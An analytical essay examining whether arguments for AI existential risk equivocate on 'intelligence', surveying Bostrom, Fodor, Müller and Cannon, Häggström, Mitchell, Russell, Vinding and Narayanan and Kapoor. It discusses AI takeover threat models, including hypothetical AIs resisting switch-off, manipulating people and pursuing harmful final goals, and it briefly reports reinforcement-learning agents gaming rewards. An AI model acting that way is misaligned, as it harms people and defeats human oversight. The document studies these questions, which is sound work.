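# Equivocation between everyday intelligence and optimization power in AI risk arguments

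## The human-dominance argument and the two senses of intelligence

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity rest on a comparison with animals. People are more intelligent than gorillas, and whether gorillas survive now depends on what people do. If a machine were more intelligent than people, human survival might likewise depend on what the machine does. Critics object that this argument equivocates, because the meaning of "intelligence" shifts from everyday cleverness to something like optimization power, a technical measure of how improbably good an agent's outcomes are by its own ranking. If the critics are right, the comparison with gorillas gives little reason for alarm unless someone adds a further claim and defends it.

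Cut down to essentials, the human-dominance argument runs:

1. Humans control the fate of other animals because humans are more intelligent than they are.
2. AI will probably become more intelligent than humans.
3. So AI could come to control the fate of humans.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the term "superintelligence" for minds that greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually every domain, made this whole argument in one answer on American radio (KVPR, 2015). He said that machines may eventually be as smart as people or smarter, that intelligence, not muscle or claws, explains why "the fate of the gorillas is now in our hands", and that machines with more than human intelligence could likewise be very powerful relative to humans. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 wiki page by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, gives a stronger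 version, in which humans *will* lose control and the future will lose most of its value. It also explains that controlling animals means that when humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get it.

The comparison is still in use. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), Elon Musk said in an interview recorded in August 2026 that chimpanzees cannot give orders to humans and that humans would find it just as hard to command an AI far cleverer than themselves. He added that such an AI might have little interest in ruling anyone, much as people mostly leave the chimpanzees in the forest alone. This is compatible with the argument, which concludes only that AI *could* take control, not that it would want to.

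### Cleverness, getting things done, and power

A logician might solve in an afternoon a problem that colleagues have struggled with for a year, yet spend months failing to get the faculty to move one examination. The mayor of the same town might have a middling school record, read slowly and dislike abstractions, but have won five elections and built a tram line over the objections of two ministries. Most people would call the logician more intelligent, but would name the mayor if asked which of them is better at achieving their goals.

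The logician excels in everyday intelligence, which covers reasoning, learning, understanding and solving intellectual problems. *The concept of intelligence* (Hand, 2007), one of the few careful philosophical analyses of this ordinary notion, concludes that to be intelligent is to have a general aptitude for activities that involve a lot of theorizing. Aptitude, unlike competence, depends on how easily someone learns, so a child's first attempts at calculus can show extraordinary intelligence before the child can do calculus. Hand infers that a one-off test cannot measure intelligence, since it records what people can do now and not how hard it was for them to learn it. Most people use the word more loosely, to mean roughly what schools and IQ tests reward.

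The mayor excels in goal-achieving ability, which is how well an agent brings about what it aims at across many goals and circumstances. Some writers on AI risk call this "intelligence". Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines intelligence as "the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and accepts the implication that a person who scores high on an IQ test but is overconfident or lacks willpower may not be very intelligent overall. This usage is natural within AI research, which also has formal measures of the ability. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, writes that reasoning, planning and learning are all "in the service of acting".

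The two abilities overlap a good deal. Hand's "theories" include plans, plots and strategies as well as proofs and hypotheses, so someone with a gift for theorizing has some, but not all, of what it takes to get things done. Hand also notes that the gift gives little or no advantage in activities that require little theorizing, such as certain sports and routine jobs. Persuading a ministry to give way probably falls in between, because it takes a lot of theorizing but also nerve, timing, and knowing whom to call.

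Neither ability is the same as power, which is actual control over people, resources and events, whatever its source. If the mayor loses the sixth election, the power goes overnight, but the skill that won the first five remains and may bring the mayor back. A dull and indolent prince who inherits an army has a great deal of power but not much of either ability. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for laymen, describes intelligence as the only advantage humans have over lions, but grants that a lone human among lions, with nothing to build tools from, would get torn to shreds. That human is as intelligent as the people who keep lions in zoos, but lacks their technology and the help of other people.

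So getting from cleverness to control takes two steps, first from cleverness to the ability to achieve goals, and then from that ability to power. Most of the dispute about equivocation concerns the first step. The second is easier but still needs support. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists the counterargument that power takes many forms, and an advantage in competence may not ultimately outweigh all the others.

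### Equivocation and how to test for it

Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, gives the argument "Bats are mammals. Bats have handles. So some mammals have handles." Nobody falls for it, because the two kinds of bat are so unlike each other. Equivocation misleads people when the meanings are close. *Clarifying Arguments*, part of a logic textbook, describes a university that announced its libraries had grown 25 percent in four years, from four million volumes to five million. Both figures may well have been right, but someone overheard a library worker say that the university had begun to count free government publications for the first time. If so, "volume" meant different things in the two figures, and some unknown share of the growth came from the change in counting.

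The textbook recommends replacing the ambiguous word with phrases that each have only one meaning, then re-examining the argument. If we choose phrases that keep every premise reasonable, the conclusion no longer follows, because a count of four million volumes under the old rule and five million under the new one does not show 25 percent growth. If we use the same phrase throughout, the argument is valid but a premise is false, because the current figure of five million is too high under the old rule.

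In the everyday sense of intelligence, the human-dominance argument is that humans control the fate of other animals because humans are better at reasoning, learning and solving intellectual problems, and that AI will probably become better at these things than humans. The premises have real support. People do reason better than gorillas, although how much of human dominance this explains is disputed. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, expects AI to become much more intelligent than people. He points to its record in Go, chess and mathematics, where people call each other brilliant for similar feats. In *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Hinton is delighted that an AI has just settled a question of the mathematician Paul Erdős with a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply to it.

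The conclusion, however, is about control, and on this reading it does not follow. The premise about animals covers one case, in which cleverness led to control in a species that already had hands, appetites, a long childhood and social groups. The argument does not show that cleverness would lead to control again for something that started without most of these, among people who had built it and could guard against it. Being better at *some* mental work is clearly not enough. A pocket calculator, as AI Impacts points out, does sums better than any human being, but it does not control people.

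The conclusion follows much more readily if "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals. If AI becomes better than humans at achieving its goals in nearly all circumstances, including those in which humans resist, then it would tend to win when its goals conflict with theirs. The conclusion still does not follow automatically, since an agent can be better than any single person and still lose to several billion of them, or can start with too few resources for its skill to matter.

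This makes the premise about AI harder to support, because it now also requires abilities such as keeping a company solvent through a recession or winning over a hostile committee. Victories at Go and new proofs in mathematics are good evidence that a system can win at Go and prove theorems, but much weaker evidence that it has these other abilities. Similarly, an IQ score would not have settled whether the logician could move the examination. High scores might still be a *sign* of a broad ability to achieve goals, but that claim needs an argument.

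The premise about animals also becomes a little weaker in the goal-achieving sense of intelligence. The claim that humans control the fate of other animals because humans are better at getting what they aim at is hard to deny, but it explains very little, because getting their way over other animals is a large part of what makes humans count as better at it. The gorilla comparison was persuasive largely because it suggested that a familiar trait, the one that separates a bright pupil from a slow one, was responsible for the whole difference. In the goal-achieving sense, the comparison no longer supports that idea.

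The two AI Impacts pages explain human dominance differently. The wiki page credits it to "cognitive abilities", while the list of ten arguments credits it to "cognitive and coordination abilities". The longer phrase makes the claim about animals more believable, because humans do a great deal together that no human could do alone. It also makes the claim about AI harder to support, because AI must then exceed humans at coordination too, and a record at chess is not evidence of that.

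### The bridging premise and three different faults

The simplest repair keeps the everyday sense of intelligence in both premises and adds a fourth statement, the bridging premise, that a large enough advantage in everyday intelligence brings a decisive advantage in the ability to achieve goals. The evidence from Go and mathematics then bears on the conclusion again, through an explicit claim about how the world works.

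Authors who set the argument out at length usually include a bridging premise of this kind, though they seldom label it as one. The *Superintelligence FAQ* answers the problem of the lone human among lions by saying that a superintelligence would have all of human civilization and technology around it to manipulate. In the standard reasoning, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) summarises it, a superintelligent AI would be far ahead of humans in strategic planning, processing speed, memory, pattern recognition and persuasion, among other things. Given these advantages, it could probably anticipate and counter any human attempt to control it. The bridging premise is implicit in the words "given these advantages". It is also partly built into the list, which puts persuasion, very nearly a way of getting what one wants, alongside memory and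 processing speed, which belong to everyday intelligence.

On Stoneham's account of equivocation, whether someone who leaves out the bridging premise equivocates depends on their reasons and not strictly on logic. A speaker who intends one meaning throughout may have a valid argument, but still equivocates if, on every reading that makes the argument valid, they have no reasons for at least one premise. They can rebut the charge by giving reasons for each premise under a single reading, and Stoneham adds that even lousy reasons will do. Suppose two people both utter the three lines and cite mathematics and Go. One means goal-achieving ability throughout and believes that great cleverness reliably brings it. This person has a reason for the premise about AI, possibly a bad one, and so does not equivocate. The other has never noticed that the argument needs such a belief, and so equivocates.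 Their words may be identical, so a transcript will often not show which of the two is speaking.

This also helps separate three complaints that are often made together. An argument is *invalid* when its premises could all be true and its conclusion false. If "intelligent" has its everyday sense, the three-line argument is invalid as it stands, and it can be made valid only by changing it, however much more AI achieves in mathematics.

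Leaving a premise unstated is a much smaller fault. "It's raining, so the match is off" omits the premise that the club cancels matches in the rain, but nobody accuses the speaker of a fallacy. Bostrom, answering a radio host in a few sentences, may have left out the bridging premise in the same way. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects to this omission when he writes that several separate claims "have been compressed into a comparative adjective". He wants anyone who brings up the gorilla to say what the machine can do and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. This is a fair demand, but an advocate of the argument might be able to meet it, and it doesn't show that the missing premise is false.

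Critics who call the bridging premise false sometimes attack a stronger claim than the argument requires. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths, yet it is not clear that elephants have dominated moths in any sense. This counts against the idea that the more intelligent species always dominates. It counts even more against the idea, which critics writing in Noema find in discussions of AI risk, that more intelligent species "naturally" cause the extinction of less intelligent ones. The bridging premise is weaker than both ideas because it applies only when the advantage in intelligence is large enough, and its defenders can reply that the elephant's is not. That reply is legitimate, but until they say roughly how large an advantage is enough, and on what scale, they could make it about almost any counterexample.

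## The charge that the premises use different meanings

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sets out the case for danger over many chapters, and two detailed critiques argue that "intelligence" changes its meaning between steps of the argument. Both critiques discuss what goals the machine would have, a question that the comparison with gorillas leaves open. An AI that could take control would threaten people only if its goals conflicted with theirs. Bostrom's answer is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth, including its people, into paperclips.

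### Fodor's three senses

The earlier critique is James Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Fodor finds three senses of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book, which he numbers and this report names. In the *task sense*, intelligence is the ability to do most or all of the mental work that humans can do. In the *quantity sense*, it is a single number that measures how effective a mind is in general, much as IQ is supposed to. In the *planning sense*, it is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A person could do well by one of these standards and badly by another, since IQ tests mostly measure memory and reasoning with words, shapes and numbers, not skill at planning.

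Fodor then goes through the steps of Bostrom's argument, including the one about self-improvement. Bostrom argues that an AI more intelligent than humans would be better than humans at building AI, because building AI is a mental task. It would therefore improve itself, each version would be better at this than the last, and its intelligence would grow exponentially. Fodor replies that the claim about building AI relies on the task sense, while the claim about exponential growth relies on the quantity sense. If intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, there is no single number to put into the growth equation. If it is a single number like IQ, it can grow exponentially, but a machine could have a very high score and still be useless at building AI.

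Bostrom also expects a superintelligent AI to acquire six "cognitive superpowers": strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. Fodor grants that an AI would have all six if it could do all the mental work that humans do. An AI that was merely good at planning might not have them. Planning helps with manipulating people or doing science, but so do many other abilities, such as fluent language.

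For absurd goals like the paperclips, Fodor thinks Bostrom has to go back to the planning sense. A pure planner might never ask whether paperclips are worth making. But human mental work includes pondering moral dilemmas, writing poetry and criticising one's own desires. Fodor finds it extraordinarily unlikely that an agent could do all of this well and remain convinced that it had no reason to pursue anything except paperclips. He sums up his view in a table, in which a "quick takeoff" is a rapid leap from human-level AI to something far beyond it:

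| Sense of "intelligence" | Quick takeoff | All six superpowers | Absurd goals | Goals never change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task sense | Highly unlikely | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| Quantity sense | Likely | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Planning sense | Unclear | Highly unlikely | Likely | Likely |

Fodor admits that the entries are vague and subjective, but argues that no single sense of "intelligence" makes all four outcomes likely. He considers this fatal to Bostrom's argument.

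Readers of the post disputed several of the entries. One replied that separate abilities can reinforce each other. If a single quantity *x* grows in proportion to its size, then d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, and growth is exponential whenever *k* is positive. With several abilities, *x* becomes a list of numbers and *k* becomes a grid showing how much each ability speeds up progress in each of the others. Runaway growth is still possible. Suppose an AI has just two abilities, programming (*p*) and mathematics (*m*), and neither helps to improve itself. If each speeds up progress in the other, so that d*p*/d*t* = *m* and d*m*/d*t* = *p*, then the total *p* + *m* grows at a rate equal to its own size, which is exponential growth even though the equations contain no single quantity called intelligence.

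Fodor accepted that this could happen, but answered that abilities might just as easily hinder each other, and that Bostrom had not made this argument. In the example, if progress in programming reduced the AI's mathematical ability, so that d*m*/d*t* = −*p*, the two abilities would rise and fall in cycles and never take off. Which case is closer to reality is an empirical question about AI research, and people can debate it while using "intelligence" in the task sense throughout.

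Another reader, using only the task sense, argued that an AI better than humans at *every* mental task is also better at improving any given skill and at building an AI that is good at everything. Fodor objected that the ability to improve a skill may have little to do with the skill itself, since playing chess well is different from writing a good chess program. This is true of chess, but the reader's argument is about building AI, where the skill and the ability to improve it are much harder to separate. Still, the argument shows only that the AI could improve itself, not how fast.

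Bostrom may not need the quantity sense. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, denies that Bostrom treats intelligence as a one-dimensional quantity. We can also compare minds without a single scale. Russell notes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but humans still decide whether chimpanzees survive. However, Bostrom's worked example of exponential growth does use a single variable, so Fodor's objection holds against at least that example.

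On absurd goals, one reader pointed to high-functioning sociopaths, who often do well at nearly everything humans can do but care very little about other people. Another observed that some famous intellectuals have combined a deep grasp of literature and moral philosophy with terrible desires. Fodor replied that an agent with these abilities would use them to find reasons against extremely narrow goals, but he conceded that it might end up with other goals still opposed to human values. The concession matters because the argument for danger depends on the AI's goals being harmful, whether or not they are absurd. An AI that outgrew paperclips and devoted itself to proving as many theorems as possible might want the same land and electricity.

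So Fodor's table mostly shows where the argument needs more support. An advocate could use the task sense throughout, but would then have to argue that AI-building skills improve together and that wide mental ability doesn't rule out harmful goals. Either claim may be false, but neither depends on a shift in meaning. The table also has no row for the ability to achieve goals. The planning sense is narrower, because the mayor who built the tram line needed nerve and contacts as well as plans. If anyone builds an agent that reliably gets its way against human resistance, it will already have whatever persuasion or strategy this takes, so Fodor's judgement that the superpowers are "highly unlikely" would not apply to it.

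### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, reduce the case for danger to a very short argument:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it might lead to human extinction.

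Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only in different senses of "intelligence". The premise about control refers to *general intelligence*, which is like human intelligence but greater. The premise about goals refers to *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal.

Decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, shows why instrumental intelligence is compatible with any goal. A rational agent chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility, Σ P(*o* | *a*) U(*o*). This is the sum, over every possible outcome *o*, of the outcome's probability given the action, P(*o* | *a*), multiplied by how much the agent values the outcome, U(*o*). A more intelligent agent estimates the probabilities better and considers more actions. But the formula doesn't require the agent to change U, which could be higher for outcomes with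 more paperclips just as well as for outcomes with more human happiness.

If the premises use different senses, the argument is invalid. Müller and Cannon therefore look for one sense that makes both premises true.

If both premises are about general intelligence, the premise about goals looks doubtful, because humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Even someone brought up to care only about paperclips could wonder whether this was a good way to spend a life. It would be odd if a mind that greatly exceeded ours in virtually every domain could not do the same. A defender would have to say that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, or would not bother to, or would never revise them, or would never act on the revised ones. Müller and Cannon reply that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones.

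If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the premise about control looks doubtful. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is superhuman at finding good moves, but it knows nothing beyond the board. It would become dangerous only if it realised, for example, that it could not win after someone had switched it off, or that bribing an opponent might be easier than outplaying one. Müller and Cannon call this stepping outside the *frame*, the set of things that count as relevant to a problem. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

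An AI that can widen its frame like the general has something close to general intelligence, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why it wouldn't also reflect on its own goals. In their example, people who warn of existential risk expect a vastly improved AlphaGo to work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but apparently not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary. They accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, but they don't think superintelligence would be the cause.

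Their two senses of intelligence do not match everyday intelligence and goal-achieving ability. Their general intelligence includes the ability to judge which goals are worth having, but everyday intelligence requires little of this. A brilliant logician could waste twenty years on a feud over an office and still be called brilliant. Their instrumental intelligence is narrower than goal-achieving ability because it stays within a given problem. The mayor may have got the tram line built by noticing that the real obstacle was a by-election in another town. That required a wide frame, but the mayor never had to ask whether trams were worth wanting.

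The two charges therefore need different answers. Critics who start from everyday intelligence say that an AI's proofs and test scores are weak evidence that it could get its way. Müller and Cannon grant that a superintelligence would escape control but doubt that it would still have bad goals.

### Reflecting on a goal and keeping it

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that all intelligence serves some goal, so both premises can be about instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, but thinks it would rarely change that goal.

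Suppose the paperclip AI considers whether it should protect ecosystems instead. Since it has not changed its goal yet, it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips would result from adopting each, and the goal it already has will nearly always win. Häggström allows for exceptions. A much more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it could find unless the paperclip AI switched to protecting ecosystems, and promise to make 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. The paperclip AI would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

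This gives a reason for drawing the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary. An AI has good reason to think about electricity, bribes and off switches, because these affect whether it reaches its final goal. It usually has no such reason to replace the goal. The general in their example fits this pattern fairly well. She gives up a battle to win the war, and nothing in the story requires her to ask whether the war is worth winning.

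Häggström also distinguishes two ways a thought can be accessible to an AI, which may be able to *consider* it or to *conclude* that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could certainly consider whether killing all humans is bad, since humans can, but it might not conclude that it is. Greater intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach because they are false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For an AI that cares only about Go, Häggström says, "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", and killing everyone is not bad in that sense if the number of wins stays the same. This is less convincing than his argument about paperclips, because people who say that killing is bad don't mean that it leads to fewer wins at Go.

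Häggström acknowledges that some philosophers would expect a superintelligent AI to give up its goal of making paperclips. Their objection requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it, but admits that his own argument is somewhat circular on this point because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. He adds that objective morality might not protect us either. If it required maximizing pleasure, a perfectly moral AI might replace human brains with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

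Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41 percent towards the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. But Dung thinks that even the Tall Order would not guarantee good behaviour. People who hold that moral judgements always motivate usually accept that a professor of ethics could write excellent papers and be completely unmoved by them. They deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements. They could say the same about an AI that explained why killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but the AI would still have killed everyone.

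A harder problem for Häggström and Dung is that people do seem to change their final goals. Dung suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. But hunger strikers can at least override their hunger for a cause they have come to believe in. Dung also answers that AI may differ from humans in this respect. That is possible, but it is a claim about how AI works, and it doesn't follow from the definition of intelligence.

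In an online discussion of the paper, Müller said he was looking for a sound argument for existential risk from AI, not denying the risk. He conceded that the argument might not need the claim that superintelligent AI would *definitely* be out of control. He had read the orthogonality thesis as meaning that an agent could not even consider moral claims that conflict with its goals. Several readers objected that, under the thesis, an agent can consider any moral claim but need not change what it wants as a result. Müller admitted that he had no theory of how goals relate to each other, but thought that people who rely on the concept of instrumental intelligence should explain more fully what it would be in the machines we are building.

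He also restated the argument as the claim that there would be an existential risk if a superintelligent AI could be out of human control and could also have any goal. He doubted whether one AI could meet both conditions. Stated this way, the dispute no longer depends on two meanings of a word.

Müller and Cannon are right that their version of the argument is invalid when one premise is about general intelligence and the other about instrumental intelligence. But it could be repaired by adding the premise that an AI with general intelligence might have, and keep, final goals that are bad for people. This premise is weaker than the orthogonality thesis because it requires only some harmful goals to survive reflection. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a similarly modest claim about orthogonality, that training an AI to be very good at means-ends reasoning does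 not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. The lack of a guarantee implies that there is some risk, but not how much.

### Mitchell, Russell and the machine that knows what we mean

People who reject the argument for danger can also shift between meanings. Russell imagines a superintelligent climate control system that is told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to do so by reducing the human population to zero. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the example makes little sense because the machine is far smarter than any human yet lacks humanlike common sense. In her view, general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgement, and these would restrain the machine.

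In February 2021, Russell and Mitchell debated a motion that the pursuit of true AI is among the greatest threats to human existence, according to *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), a notice from Russell's research centre, CHAI. Much of the debate was about the word "intelligence". Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we really mean when our instructions are incomplete. In a later debate she called the opposite view the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence". *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* discusses this charge and partly defends the view against it.

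Ordinary usage supports Mitchell. We wouldn't call a waiter intelligent if he was told to clear the tables and threw the plates out of the window. Everyday intelligence includes understanding, so a machine with far more of it than we have should understand a simple request about the climate. But the waiter might have understood the request and thrown the plates out because he hated the restaurant. Similarly, a machine that understands what we mean must also care about it in order to do it.

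Russell makes this point against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell answers that the machine may be well aware of the problems, but if its objective leaves out what people value, it has no reason to avoid harming it. He compares the machine to a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

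If "intelligent" means "good at understanding", a superintelligent machine would know what we meant by a request but might not do it. If "intelligent" also means "having decent values", the machine would probably do what we meant, but it is much harder to show that powerful future AI will be intelligent in this sense. A machine that lacked those values and was better than us at strategy, hacking and persuasion would be just as dangerous if we refused to call it intelligent.

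Mitchell gives reasons for connecting understanding with values, so by Stoneham's standard she can answer the charge of equivocation. Her *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) draws on research into embodied cognition, the study of how thinking depends on the body, to conclude that human intelligence is a closely integrated system in which emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense may be impossible to separate. In her Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she adds that a generally intelligent AI would probably have to develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches a similar view from biology, arguing that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values.

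These are reasons to expect an intelligent AI to have *some* values, but they give little basis for predicting which ones. A stoat's intelligence involves values, but those values don't protect the rabbits it hunts. Some people with the emotions, bodies and upbringing that Mitchell describes have used their intelligence to plan massacres. Mitchell also writes that she can't prove general intelligence is inseparable from the traits she lists.

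Reinforcement learning offers some evidence that a system's skill and its goals can vary independently. Programmers specify a reward and train a system to collect as much of it as possible. Dung points out that such systems can become excellent at collecting almost any reward, however pointless. Some systems trained on video games have learned to move in circles forever because this earned points, instead of playing the game as its designers intended. But video games are much simpler than the real world, and Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the ability to carry out many complex real-world tasks. If it could not, Mitchell would be partly right, because abilities of that breadth would put some limits on which goals a machine could have.

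## The charge that mental ability is mistaken for power

Müller, Cannon and Mitchell disagree with their opponents about how a mind works, such as whether it would question its own goals. Other critics focus mostly on what people use besides their minds to get their way, such as hands, tools, money, colleagues and official positions. They complain that writers on AI risk credit the brain alone for what people achieve with these. Settling on one meaning of "intelligence" would not answer this complaint, since a machine could think better than anyone alive and still lack most of what it would need to get its way.

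### The brain as one tool among many

In *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* (2017), Magnus Vinding disputes the claim, also made in the *Superintelligence FAQ*, that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions. He points out that a competent head with no arms or legs could do nothing about a lion. Humans walk upright, have vocal cords and nimble hands, and have a brain that can take in culture. Together these traits let them build up the technology that now keeps lions at a distance.

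Vinding wants writers to say whether they mean cognitive abilities or the ability to achieve goals. In his account, the ability to achieve goals comes from a large set of tools, of which the brain is necessary but almost never sufficient. He also denies that intelligence is a single thing in the brain, since someone can be a mathematical genius and hopeless with people. He agrees that IQ is informative, but compares it to a country's gross domestic product, which sums up countless different activities in one number. Nobody fears that GDP will suddenly explode once it reaches a certain level. He suggests that world GDP is a better guide to how well a randomly chosen person can achieve their goals than that person's IQ is. This is plausible, because someone of average intelligence today can cross an ocean in a day and recover from infections that killed medieval kings.

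Vinding was responding to a conversation that cited John von Neumann, a mathematician whose accomplishments were far beyond those of an average brain. Vinding accepts this but doubts that von Neumann would have been any good at taking over the world. He quotes a remark attributed to von Neumann, which urges dropping bombs today instead of tomorrow, and says he would sooner look to Putin or Trump for a world-conquering brain. One reported remark is weak evidence of anyone's judgement. Von Neumann also had some power, since he served on the US Atomic Energy Commission. But he got there because people who already had power wanted his advice, which fits Vinding's view reasonably well.

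The same conversation contains a good reply to Vinding. Even if power comes mostly from tools, tools amplify whatever advantage their user has, so a quick takeover by AI becomes more likely as technology advances. A brilliant machine among hunter-gatherers would have had little to work with, whereas today it would find banks, laboratories and factories already connected to the internet. Vinding answers that everyone else has better tools too, that an AI would have more technology to master before it could take over, and that a more advanced society may know more about the risks. The first answer is stronger for tools like safes, which protect their owners regardless of skill, than for tools like trading accounts, which benefit better traders more.

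The economist Robin Hanson had argued earlier that the source of an agent's advantage hardly matters. In a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson (2012) replied to a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that warned of machines superior to people in manufacturing, scientific discovery, charisma and strategy, among other things. Hanson replaced the words for machines in their warning with "descendants", and it still made sense. He argued that the older generation has reason to worry if its descendants have more capacity and different values. In his view, it makes little difference whether they are machines or flesh, or whether they rely on intelligence or raw physical power.

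Hanson thinks this worry is ancient. He argues that human capacity has grown throughout history, that the growth has sped up, and that values change faster when capacity does. Since lifespans have not shortened, people now see more of this change in their lifetimes, and they share the world with younger, more powerful people whose values they may dislike. Readers objected that the differences between generations are tiny compared with those between people and a machine whose goal is to turn the Earth into computer hardware. They added that the young have seldom had both the ability and the desire to exterminate the old.

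These objections are about values. On capacity, Hanson's version has an advantage over the human-dominance argument because it never mentions intelligence and so cannot equivocate on the word. But avoiding the word is not evidence that AI will have more capacity than people.

### Whether "intelligence" explains anything

In *The Futility of Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, XiXiDu complains that people say an AI would have an "intelligence advantage" as if this explained how it would win. XiXiDu proposes two exercises. In the first, we delete the word "intelligence" and see whether the sentence loses anything. "The AI will take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" becomes "The AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology", which seems to tell us just as much. In the second, we replace "intelligence" with "magic" and ask whether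 we would predict anything different.

One reader, Yvain, compared "intelligence" to "fast". A cheetah might win a race because it is fast, because it had a head start or because the other animals weren't trying, so "it won because it was fast" rules out the other two explanations. Similarly, saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent rules out luck and superior numbers. Another reader noticed that the deletion exercise works only because the sentence already names the method. A sentence might instead say that the AI will use its intelligence to take over by some means that nobody can foresee. People can't foresee countless things, and very few of those lead to control of the world. "Intelligence" is a reasonable name for whatever picks out those few.

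These replies show that the word can explain a victory, but not that we can easily tell when it does. A third reader imagined a general who wins four evenly matched battles in a row and credits his genius. If geniuses always win and other generals win half the time, 1 in 16 of the others will also win all four. If half of all generals are geniuses, the probability that a general with four wins is a genius is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/16), or about 94 percent. If only one general in a hundred is a genius, the probability falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/16), or about 14 percent. Even a general who is a genius at tactics might not be good at anything else.

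Yvain answered this with the example of a dog, which can't understand Clausewitz's *On War* when we read it aloud. A dog would also make a terrible chess player, politician or chef, so whatever it lacks must be fairly general. Yvain expects greater intelligence to keep bringing such broad advantages above the human level. The third reader wasn't so sure, because some activities have a ceiling. Computers have solved draughts (checkers) and shown that perfect play always ends in a draw, so a person with the solution could draw against any opponent, however intelligent. If much of life is like draughts, extra intelligence would soon stop helping. The dog example doesn't settle this, since it shows only that dogs are far below the ceiling and that people are either below it or at it.

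### Narayanan and Kapoor on capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the charge part of a general view of AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world roughly as electricity did, through decades of adoption that people and institutions control. They write, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), that "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are slippery concepts, and they propose to unpack intelligence into "capability and power". Capability is roughly what a system can do. Power is "the ability to modify one's environment", and they think it is the property that matters. This definition is closer to the ability to achieve goals than to actual control, although something without goals, such as a runaway bulldozer, can also modify its environment.

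Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human power to technology rather than the brain. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded the best possible forecasting, so AI could probably do much better. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would expect a person transported from that savanna to predict elections. People today can do it because they have polls, statistics and training. They will also be able to use AI as it improves, so human performance will improve along with that of machines.

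This leads to their boldest claim, that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens answers that this is true by construction, since any improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the people who use it. Chess suggests that the claim could hold even when the people contribute nothing. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for about two decades that a human and a machine together beat the strongest machine alone. By around 2013, according to oliviahelens, the human had nothing left to contribute. Such a team is still as good as the machine, but only because the human can copy the machine's moves.

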